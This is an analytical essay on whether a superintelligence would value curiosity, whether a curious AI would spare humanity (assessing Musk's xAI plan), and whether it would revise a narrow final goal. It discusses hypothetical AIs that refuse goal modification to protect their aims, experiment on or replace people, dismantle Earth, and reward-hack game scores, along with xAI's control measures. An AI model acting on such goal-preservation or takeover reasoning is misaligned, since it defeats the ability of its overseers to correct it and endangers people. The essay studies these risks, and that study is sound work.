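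A loop-breaker also has to distinguish bad repetition, such as writing the same word fifty times in an essay, from good repetition, such as making identical paperclips in a paperclip factory. Developers would want it to step in only when repetition wasn't achieving anything. It would then never interrupt the cheesecake eater, because every cheesecake serves the eater's goal.

Pressman could reply that he means something broader, since he thinks human boredom depends on a property of the whole system, such as how fast it is learning. A drive like that might interrupt productive repetition too. It is hard to say which kind developers will build, but the choice could affect what the agent wants. If the loop-breaker is a filter that blocks repeated output, the agent needn't want it and might prefer to lose it. If developers reward the agent for learning throughout its training, it seems more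 likely to want to learn.

### Whether utility theory has room for boredom

Pressman also thinks that the standard theory of rational choice has misled people about boredom. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and maximised expected utility. Pressman claims that the classic version can't represent boredom or a preference for novelty. He gives the example of missing summer in winter and winter in summer, which seems to leave summer without a fixed utility.

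Whether he is right depends on what counts as an outcome. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that an outcome can be a snapshot of the world at one time or a whole history of the universe, and that utilities over snapshots can't capture everything people care about. Utilities over histories can easily represent boredom. For example, the utility of a history of four seasons could be the number of times the season changes. Four summers in a row would score 0, while summer, winter, summer, winter would score 3. An agent that maximises the expected number of changes always wants the next season to be different, and it satisfies all the conditions of the theorem.

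The trouble is that utilities over histories can represent almost anything. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Wei Dai describes a program that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. He says no utility function can reproduce these choices. Tyler answers that one can, if the utilities depend on which pair is offered. Dai replies that redefining the choices this way might let you represent every possible agent but would defeat the purpose of the theory.

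AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* cites Rohin Shah for the general result that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history above every other. So we can't infer from a superintelligence's consistency whether it would repeat itself forever. Pressman is more convincing when he says that utility theory is the wrong level at which to look for the causes of preferences. To predict whether an AI will get bored, we have to know how it acquired its preferences.

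### Evidence from people, animals and machines

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* reports three experiments that varied how much useful information people could get from their surroundings. People reported more boredom when there was little to learn, and those who were more bored explored more. This fits the idea that boredom helps people decide when to stop exploiting what they have and look for something better. The paper also suggests that seeking information is so useful that people have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or individual development. The experiments, as described, support the idea about boredom better than this one, since bored people might explore more whether or not they value information for its own sake.

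In a classic type of experiment, researchers control how much an animal has eaten, and its behaviour changes as food becomes less valuable to it. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built a machine that similarly loses interest in information. They note that psychologists still disagree about whether boredom rouses people or makes them sluggish.

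Yu and colleagues' agent moved around a simulated square in which some places pulled it in and others pushed it away. It learned what its actions would do from 30,000 steps of experience. One part of the agent predicted what would happen next from the current situation and the chosen action. Another part made the same prediction without knowing the action. As this second part learned what the agent usually did, its predictions caught up with the first part's. The agent earned a reward only while the second part was improving, so it had to keep finding new things to do. Yu and colleagues compare the two parts to a child who throws a ball and a dog that learns to catch it, where the child has to invent a new throw once the dog can catch all the old ones.

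Across 128 runs of each version, the trained agent with boredom made predictions that were off by 1.24% on average. A curious agent without boredom, which earned rewards for improving its own predictions, was off by 1.29%, and an agent that moved at random was off by 22%. The advantage of boredom over ordinary curiosity was statistically clear but small, and the two agents explored about equally widely. Another version, whose rewards were random noise, was off by only 1.63%, so most of the improvement over random movement didn't depend on curiosity.

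These results give only modest support to the claim that curiosity and boredom are useful to a learner that starts out knowing nothing. They don't test Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative, because none of the agents explored by calculating how information would serve some further goal. The experiment does show that engineers can reward an agent solely for learning. Some developers of language models seem interested in related methods. The *‘RL exploration’ directory*, a reading list on exploration in machine learning, includes a 2025 paper about an "exploratory bonus" for models that learn from human feedback.

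### Whether means harden into ends

Humans are the best evidence that a means can become an end. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and evolution produced creatures that enjoy it. As Yudkowsky says in *In Praise of Boredom*, people now explore for the sake of exploring, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. He thinks evolved aliens might or might not have acquired a similar boredom in a similar way.

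The same thing could happen to an AI. Training strengthens whatever works, and an AI that likes investigating things may behave just like one that investigates only because it expects the results to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded by its developers early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. But they expect these instincts to look very unlike human curiosity. So the two sides could agree that some means will become ends and still disagree about whether people would recognise the results as worthwhile.

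In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Yudkowsky gave a medium chance that an evolved alien species would want a steady supply of novelty, and a low chance that a paperclip maximiser would if it arose from self-improving code or careless programming. A reader fairly complained that he hadn't given supporting arguments. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing also may not fit either category.

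Tyler doubts that hardened means are worth keeping. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function that had about 8,000 parts. He argues that an engineer who knew the aim was to win at chess could replace them all with something equally good, and that insisting on keeping them would only limit the machine. He thinks human values are implementation details of the same sort.

Another commenter asks him to imagine a Deep Blue that enjoyed carrying out those 8,000 parts whether or not it won. Losing them would be a disaster for that machine, and it wouldn't care what its programmers had been aiming for. This seems to be the right answer to Tyler, because where a value came from doesn't settle whether its owner has a reason to keep it. People don't value friendship any less when they learn why it evolved.

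Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if a self-modifying AI started out with a curiosity drive, it might replace it with a more efficient calculation that never got distracted by useless puzzle games. For an AI that values investigation only as a means, they say, adding a feeling of curiosity would be like taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, which wouldn't help with the shopping and might keep you from ever getting into the car.

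This argument is convincing if the AI sees its curiosity as a tool, but not if it wants discovery for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI with 200 strange wants would turn down an offer of happiness, and by the same reasoning an AI that loved discovery would refuse to become a calculator that didn't love it. They allow for this when they say that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to pursue information in an emotional way. An AI that did prefer it could use the calculation for practical work and keep the puzzle games for pleasure.

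A superintelligence might never get to choose whether to keep curiosity as a goal, because the drive could be gone before the system was able to protect its goals. A developer who cared only about performance could give a system strong curiosity early in training, when it knew too little to judge what was worth learning, and then let the curiosity fade as its judgement improved.

Even if a taste for novelty did survive, it might be too weak to matter. Suppose the cheesecake eater gets a bonus *m* each time it tries a new recipe, simply because it likes new things. The best number of trials is then given by

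*n* + 1 = √((*T* + 1)/(1/2 − *m*)).

In this model, a liking for novelty has little effect until it reaches a threshold. Over a million turns, the agent explores 0.14% of the time with no novelty bonus, 0.32% with a bonus of 0.4, and 1% with a bonus of 0.49. With a bonus of 0.5 or more, a new recipe is worth at least as much on average as the best possible old one, so the agent never repeats a recipe.

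The jump is so sharp because this agent values the thousandth repetition of a recipe as much as the first. If each repetition were worth less than the last, as it usually is for people, a much weaker taste for novelty could be enough to keep the agent exploring. It might still count different things as repetitions than people do. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that did get bored wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human.

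## Whether a curious superintelligence would keep humans

Suppose a love of discovery did survive training and was strong enough to shape what a superintelligence did with the world. Elon Musk argued in July 2023, when he introduced xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, that such a machine would be safe for people. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

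Musk preferred this to programming morality into a machine because, NBC San Diego reported, someone would then have to decide whose morality to use. He presented it only as the best idea he had, and said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could.

The plan protects people only if the AI finds humans interesting, finds them more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter and energy, and can satisfy that interest only with people who are alive, free and well. The comparison with asteroids supports the first condition but has little bearing on the other two.

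### Whether people would interest it

Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He would like to think that humans are objectively more interesting than moon rocks, since they are harder to predict and can do more complicated things. But an AI might be interested in the wrong part of them. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats if the most complex thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, and feed everyone sludge if human food culture followed from a few taste receptors.

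A curious superintelligence might not prefer living things to lifeless ones. By some mathematical measures of complexity, random noise is more complex than humans, who are more complex than moon rocks. An AI whose curiosity drew it to complexity in this sense could behave well throughout training and later want to replace people with noise.

Developers could avoid this outcome by rewarding the AI for learning, as Yu and colleagues did with their simulated agent. Nobody can get better at predicting pure noise, so the AI would get no reward for watching it. But it would also stop getting rewards for studying people once it had learned what they were like. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

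### Interesting compared with what else

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would free resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and that the AI would then never see how humanity might have developed.

This is a better argument than the one about asteroids, because it considers what the AI would gain by using people's resources for something else. A purely curious AI should keep humanity if

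*H* > *r* × *m*,

where *H* is how much humanity interests it, *r* is the amount of resources people need, and *m* is the interest it could get by spending one more unit of resources elsewhere. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so *r* would be very small for a machine that could collect the rest. If the machine could think of nothing to build but more of the same robot, *m* would be very small too.

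However, a superintelligence could probably think of other things that would interest it. Patel suggested a million varieties of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, similarly asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make the AIs different from each other. Alexander suggests a race of sentient lizard-people, which might seem more interesting to the AI after it had studied humans for a thousand years. Suppose humanity is worth 1,000 points of interest, and the same resources could support five invented species worth 300 points each. The AI would gain 500 points by replacing humanity, and would keep humanity only if it could think of nothing that scored higher for the same resources.

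Sparing people would also mean giving up a larger share of the available resources at the start. A new superintelligence would be on Earth, surrounded by the resources people depend on, and Earth has about half the mass of the four inner planets. Leaving these resources alone until it could collect most of the Sun's light might slow its research.

A defender of the plan could reply that humanity is the only known civilisation that arose without a designer. The AI might learn more from humans than from lizard-people it had designed, since it would already know a good deal about the lizard-people. This seems to be a real reason for a curious AI to value humans, but it would weaken as the AI learned more about them.

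### What it would do with the people it kept

Alexander's shortest objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke at them. Shin was reminded of the 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors forever.

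Patel said that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk pointed out that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. But people have also used chimpanzees in medical experiments, and even a chimpanzee in a good reserve has no say over its size. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to.

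Curiosity doesn't include sympathy. Human researchers turn down informative but cruel experiments because they care about the subjects, or because a law or an ethics committee stops them. Their curiosity is a reason to run the experiments. An AI that cared about patients but was also curious about their disease would have a reason to cure everyone and a reason to leave some of them untreated.

### A sample, a simulation or a civilisation

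An AI that needed living people might not need many. The margin of error in a random survey of *n* people is roughly 1/√*n*, which is about three percentage points for a thousand people and a tenth of a point for a million. A million is about one person in 8,000, and for most questions about what humans are like, adding the rest would improve the answer very little.

Alexander doubts that the AI would keep even a sample. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and study simulations, most of them crude. The residents of the computer game *SimCity* have little more than preferences about traffic, and an AI studying traffic would need nothing more detailed. He expects the AI to eventually lose interest in intelligent life and dismantle the Earth to build a particle accelerator. Alexander admits that he is being a bit overdramatic, but his argument that the AI would study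 simulations instead of people doesn't depend on the more extreme details.

A civilisation has features that a sample of humans lacks, such as languages, markets, religions and feuds, which depend on large numbers of people with a shared history. Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. An AI with that question would have a reason to keep the whole civilisation running and to interfere with it as little as possible, which would also give it a reason not to stop a plague or a war.

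Even this question might not require real people. The AI could run a detailed simulation many times from the same starting point, changing one thing each time, whereas real history happens only once. It would prefer real history only if it cared about what actually happens to humanity as well as what could happen. Mowshowitz adds that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

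### The best case for the plan

Curiosity may be easier to define than morality. Engineers have already written reward functions for it without first settling any ethical disputes. Alexander finds this part of the plan attractive. He dislikes the idea of building one culture's present values into AI, partly because it could prevent the kind of moral progress that turned people against slavery.

The trouble is that simple definitions of curiosity go wrong in much the same way as simple definitions of goodness. Suppose an AI tries to maximise

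share of facts known = facts it knows ÷ facts there are.

An AI that wants to know as large a share of the world as possible can raise that share by learning, or by destroying what it doesn't yet know. In Alexander's example, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system might prefer an empty solar system, which it could know completely. Another AI, curious only about things that already exist, might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated. He suspects that, for most formal definitions, something humans find very boring would fit better than anything they find interesting.

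Training may not produce the intended kind of curiosity anyway. Developers could reward an AI for finding lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons, and everything it did might still fit either of these bad definitions of curiosity. This inner alignment problem applies to any goal, but Alexander thinks it could be worse for curiosity because the goals close to the intended one are unusually nasty. A paperclip maximiser might kill people for their atoms, but it would have little reason to experiment on them once it understood them well enough to get its way.

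He proposes instead an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, whereas an AI whose final goal was curiosity might ignore that instruction. Developers could also practice for years with obedient AI doing ordinary office work, and later ask it to help make its successors safe.

Musk's answer, as he told Patel, is that humans won't be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that his plan isn't certain to work. If he is right about control, obedience will sooner or later fail, and an AI with some reason to keep people would be better than one with none. But Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger's reply that people can instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

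The plan looks stronger as a way to avoid the emptiest futures. If humans are going to lose control whatever they do, a successor that loved discovery would be unlikely to turn the galaxy into copies of one object, provided its curiosity resembled the human kind. Someone who thinks a future without humans can be valuable enough could want such a successor while still expecting the plan to fail at keeping people alive.

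Musk had another reason to avoid teaching an AI morality: the "Waluigi effect", the idea that a machine trained to be good also learns exactly how to be bad and can easily flip. Alexander saw little evidence for this in 2023, and he noted that if it were true, a curious AI could also flip and prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

### What xAI has since said and done

Musk was still making the argument in 2026, but xAI's safety documents don't rely on it. The company opened its February 2025 draft framework and its August 2025 framework by linking its work to understanding the universe. In the December 2025 version, xAI accepts that AIs may develop values at odds with humanity's interests and cause widespread harm. Its remedy is to train models to be honest and to have "values conducive to controllability", such as obeying a hierarchy of instructions. This is much closer to Alexander's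 advice than to Musk's plan.

The December framework mentions truth-seeking AI, but under the heading of public understanding, where xAI says it is exploring tools to help people sort through inaccurate or biased material. For loss of control, its numerical condition for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The August framework had the same threshold, and AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The objection seems right, since an AI that wanted to dismantle the Earth could pass the test if it was honest about it.

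By the time of its June 2026 framework, xAI had put "maximally truth-seeking" AI into its mission statement. To prevent loss of control, however, it relies mainly on measures that don't depend on the AI being curious: oversight, training against deception and flattery, and testing AI agents in closed environments.

The shift from "curious" to "truth-seeking" matters for Musk's argument because only a desire for more discoveries would give an AI a reason to keep humans around to study. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and its prospectus for investors, the *S-1/A* (2026), defines truth-seeking as the relentless pursuit of "what is objectively true about reality". An AI could hold true beliefs without telling people the truth, and even a truthful AI might not want to discover more. Patel told Musk that an AI could be rigorous about physics and still lie to its makers, noting that scientists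 in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics. Musk replied that physics can't be fooled, and that xAI was working on tools to trace where a model's thinking goes wrong.

Other events suggest that xAI has not settled on curiosity as its safeguard. In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, after a backlash over sexualised images of real people, Musk said that Grok should have a "moral constitution". Sceptics asked who would define its morality (Business Today, 2026), an objection Musk himself had raised in 2023. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

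Musk reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably escape human control, so SpaceX must build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who was first if nobody could control the result. Being first could matter if the builder could choose the machine's values, but Alexander argues in his point about training that nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

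### Survival as a separate question

Musk told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to continue, "ideally" including human intelligence. He described himself as very pro-human, but he also expects robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy. A civilisation of curious machines could spread intelligence and understand the universe even if no humans survived.

Whether an AI has interesting goals and whether humans survive it are separate questions. Carlsmith's kind, law-abiding paperclip lovers have a dull goal but would be safe to live beside. A superintelligence that loved physics and had no sympathy for anyone could take the Earth apart to build a better instrument. Survival depends on whether the AI gives weight to what people want, whether anyone can still make it obey, and how much it would gain by using people's resources. So a forecaster who became convinced that a superintelligence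 would love discovery might expect a less monotonous future, but would have little reason to think humans were more likely to survive.

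## Whether a superintelligence would revise a narrow goal

Suppose training leaves a superintelligence with a final goal that people would find empty, such as filling the universe with metal cubes. It might still give up that goal, as people give up ambitions that come to seem silly. A mind that could out-argue every philosopher should arguably notice that such a universe is pointless.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a superintelligence would not revise a narrow goal. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible, and someone offers to rebuild it so that it pursues happiness. The AI accurately predicts that its new self would be happy and would never want to change back, but would spend some resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. It declines because there would be fewer cubes.

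Suppose an alien offers you a pill that would make you care only about titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg people not to cure you, because a cure would mean fewer cubes. But that isn't a good reason to take the pill, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI has no better reason to accept happiness.

If *C* is the number of cubes, the AI accepts a change of goal only if

expected *C* after the change > expected *C* without it.

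Suppose a superintelligence that values only making cubes could make 10³⁰ of them as it is. If it changed itself to be happy, it would divert a tenth of its resources from making cubes. It would refuse the change because it would make only 0.9 × 10³⁰ cubes, and it gives no weight to how satisfied it would be afterwards.

Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". It does not extend to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something relevant. He thinks that for software, preserving final goals is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little if someone deletes one copy, provided the other copies still have the same final goals.

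The argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal about the future, judges every option by that goal, and would bring about less of what it now wants by changing the goal. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that it is not irrational for an agent to abandon a goal. For example, on Monday Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it, but nobody does. She drops the goal at bedtime and turns down a slice on Tuesday, so she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

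An obvious reply to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* is that an agent who lets herself lose a goal makes a mistake while she still has it. In the online debate about the paper, a critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. If she doesn't press it, she knowingly ensures that the wall will never be blue while she still wants it to be. That looks like a mistake, at least if she wants a blue wall and not merely to act on whatever goal she happens to have.

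Another participant expresses this difference in symbols. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times. An agent could judge all of them by its present values *V*₀, or judge each by the values it will have by then:

present values: *V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + …

values at the time: *V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + …

An agent that maximises the first sum will protect its values, while one that maximises the second would want to rewrite its values immediately to make them very easy to satisfy. Neither agent is open-minded in the sense of looking for better reasons.

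One of the paper's authors replied that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and agreed that AIs might keep them for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The practical worry largely remains, because developers want AIs that can finish long projects, and an AI that could drop its goals overnight would be bad at that.

### When changing a goal serves the old one

An agent can sometimes achieve more of its goal by giving that goal up. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI, which reads its source code. The captor cares about ecosystems and demands that the maximiser adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷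 paperclips as big as Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it adopts the captor's goal.

Bostrom describes cases in which an AI might change its own final goals. It might make keeping its word a final goal, and let others inspect its code, so that they would trust it enough to trade. It might also delete part of its goals if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. In all these cases the AI uses its old goal to decide whether to make the change, and never concludes that making paperclips was a poor goal.

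### Stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question whether a superintelligence would judge everything by a fixed goal. They examine the argument that AI threatens humanity because superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect that humans couldn't control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning does change, it doesn't follow from the two premises that AI threatens humanity.

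They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

A chess program can't question its goal because it has no information about anything beyond the board, which is also why it isn't dangerous. To threaten anyone, it would have to start thinking about things like its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think about such things wouldn't also ask whether winning matters. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent,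 or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but they don't expect it to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, but might not conclude that it was true. Intelligence helps a mind avoid false conclusions, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go-playing superintelligence took "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", its intelligence would lead it to reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, because under that definition the claim is false.

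Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might hold on to a bad goal, and Häggström takes a position on each:

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that humans can |
| It can reflect but wouldn't | It would sometimes reflect on its final goals, but how often is unclear and may depend on its design |
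| It would reflect but never revise | Mostly yes, apart from special cases such as the ultimatum |
| It would revise but not act on the new goal | No, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve |

Häggström argues that an AI needs a standard to compare paperclips with ecosystems, and that a paperclip maximiser's standard is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence couldn't rise above that standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a permanently fixed final goal.

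Müller and Cannon make a good case that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but their examples don't show why it would want to change them. A general rethinks a battle because she wants to win the war. An adult lets a child win at chess because the child's enjoyment matters to the adult. A player who didn't care about the child could take the same wider view, notice the child's disappointment and still choose to win.

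Those who think a superintelligence would revise a narrow goal could reply that humans revise their deepest goals. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that the human counterparts of an AI's final goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what they want. Neither suggestion fully explains someone who gives up a comfortable life for a cause, but such a person may have cared about justice all along, so their deepest goal may not have changed.

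### Whether moral knowledge would move it

If there are objective moral truths, they might provide the motive that Müller and Cannon need. Häggström points out that a sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover these truths, and that knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls these three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order. If knowledge didn't lead to action, the Go player could work out that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and still care only about Go.

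Moral realism is the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and moral internalism is the view that sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism.

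He then argues that even a strong version of internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give wise advice, yet feel no pull to do what is right. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, perhaps because he uses moral words without fully meaning them. So if a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

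A realist might insist that a mind unable to make genuine moral judgements isn't superintelligent, but such a mind could still plan better than humanity. Bostrom adds that even if a moral belief could motivate an agent, a strong enough standing desire could override that motivation.

Moral understanding may be easy to acquire. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is useful evidence against stories in which a superintelligence causes a disaster because it misunderstands what people meant, but it doesn't show whether a machine with a different final goal would care.

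### Whether learning ties ability to values

Some goals may also help a mind become intelligent in the first place. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to morally relevant facts may develop together. If so, a system that learned to do one very well would usually learn the other, and removing its moral sensitivity might damage the rest of its intelligence. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but unlikely.

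*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. It argues that evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible for organisms, but a spider's learning also depends on its needs, and people wouldn't want a future built around those needs. Even if every intelligence has built-in values, they may not be ones that humans share.

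Dung thinks today's methods give some support to the opposite view. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can. This can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have exploited a flaw in the scoring by going round in circles to collect points, with great skill but to no purpose. These are narrow tasks, though, and Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some could, the training that produced a superintelligence would limit its possible goals, though perhaps not to good ones.

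### Goals that have to be learned

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a superintelligence would begin with a definite goal to protect. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that would snap if anyone used them, or clips in a computer simulation. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

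The idea that an AI could revise its final goal faces a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI changes the goal for a reason, that reason depends on some further standard, which must have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution is for the AI to make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that coheres best with its other aims and its beliefs about the world. It would reject a version that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres, or one that called for a material that doesn't exist. He thinks coherence can guide this reasoning without being a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they set out to be happy and gradually work out what that would involve.

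Coherence can also count against a strange goal. Petersen discusses Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. A mind that wanted to carry out long plans would have trouble keeping a goal that set it against its future self in this way. This objection doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

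Petersen accepts that a perfectly coherent agent could still be cruel, so he needs a further step to get from coherence to ethics. Software can split and copy itself, so an AI planning for the long term would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant working on the same project. It would want both to pursue its goals. Petersen argues that the AI must likewise see its makers as earlier stages of a project it has inherited. Its makers wanted paperclips that could hold paper, which are no use in a world without people or paper. The AI also could not draw a sharp line between its makers and the rest of humanity, so it would look for the goal that fits best with everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

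The argument is weakest where it moves from descendants to makers. A woman who wants her children to run the family shop needn't obey her grandparents, and an AI could likewise know exactly what its makers intended without caring. The argument is stronger if the AI is undecided about what its goal means, because its makers' intentions are then an obvious place to look.

Petersen doesn't claim to have shown that people are safe. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, partly because his case needs several claims to be true at once. For example, six independent claims, each with an 82% chance of being true, would all be true about 30% of the time. His argument also wouldn't apply if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, because the AI would then have nothing to learn.

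### Minds that outgrow their goals

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel develops Weinbaum's idea of open-ended intelligence. An open-ended mind maintains itself as a distinct individual in unpredictable conditions, and it also transforms itself into something it can foresee only crudely. Its other goals mostly serve these two processes, and they come and go as it develops. Goertzel would therefore reject the picture of a mind with a fixed goal that it either keeps or revises.

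When a reward maximiser expects an action to go well in some circumstances and badly in others, it averages the results into one number. Goertzel suggests that an open-ended mind could instead consider both sets of circumstances separately and learn from them, perhaps changing its idea of the action or of what counts as a reward. His own AI system, OpenCog, can reason about its reward function and refine it.

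Goertzel says that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because that would destroy it as an individual. He doesn't say that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, only that it would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence. People would have good reason to fear such a machine whether or not it met his definition of intelligence. A forecast depends on which kind of machine people will build, and Goertzel himself says that most researchers working on agents that learn from experience have pursued reward maximisation.

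Even if people did build open-ended minds, Goertzel thinks nobody could generally foresee what goals those minds would have after transforming themselves. Totschnig (2019) similarly argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal. He asks how confident people can be that the new goal would include respect for human beings.

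### Goals that need interpreting

An AI can be firmly attached to its goal and still have to decide what the goal means. One proposal that Petersen discusses has the AI assign a probability to each possible version of its goal and maximise the average:

score = *p*₁*U*₁ + *p*₂*U*₂ + …,

where *p*₁ is the probability that *U*₁ is the right version. The AI would change these probabilities as it learned more, so in one sense it would have an open mind about its own ends.

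Its interpretation could still be bad. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that only usable paperclips count and a 40% chance that anything with the right shape counts. It can make 1,000 usable clips or 10,000 tiny ones that can't hold paper. The usable clips score 1,000 on either interpretation, while the tiny ones have an expected score of 4,000. The AI therefore makes tiny clips, although it thinks they probably don't count. It would make usable ones only if it thought there was less than a 10% chance that the tiny ones count.

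An agent's goals can also conflict. An AI that wants both to obey its owner and to protect the public will sometimes have to decide which matters more. Trying to make its goals coherent might lead it to a thoughtful compromise, but it might just as consistently decide that obedience was the real goal and that protecting the public had only been a means to it.

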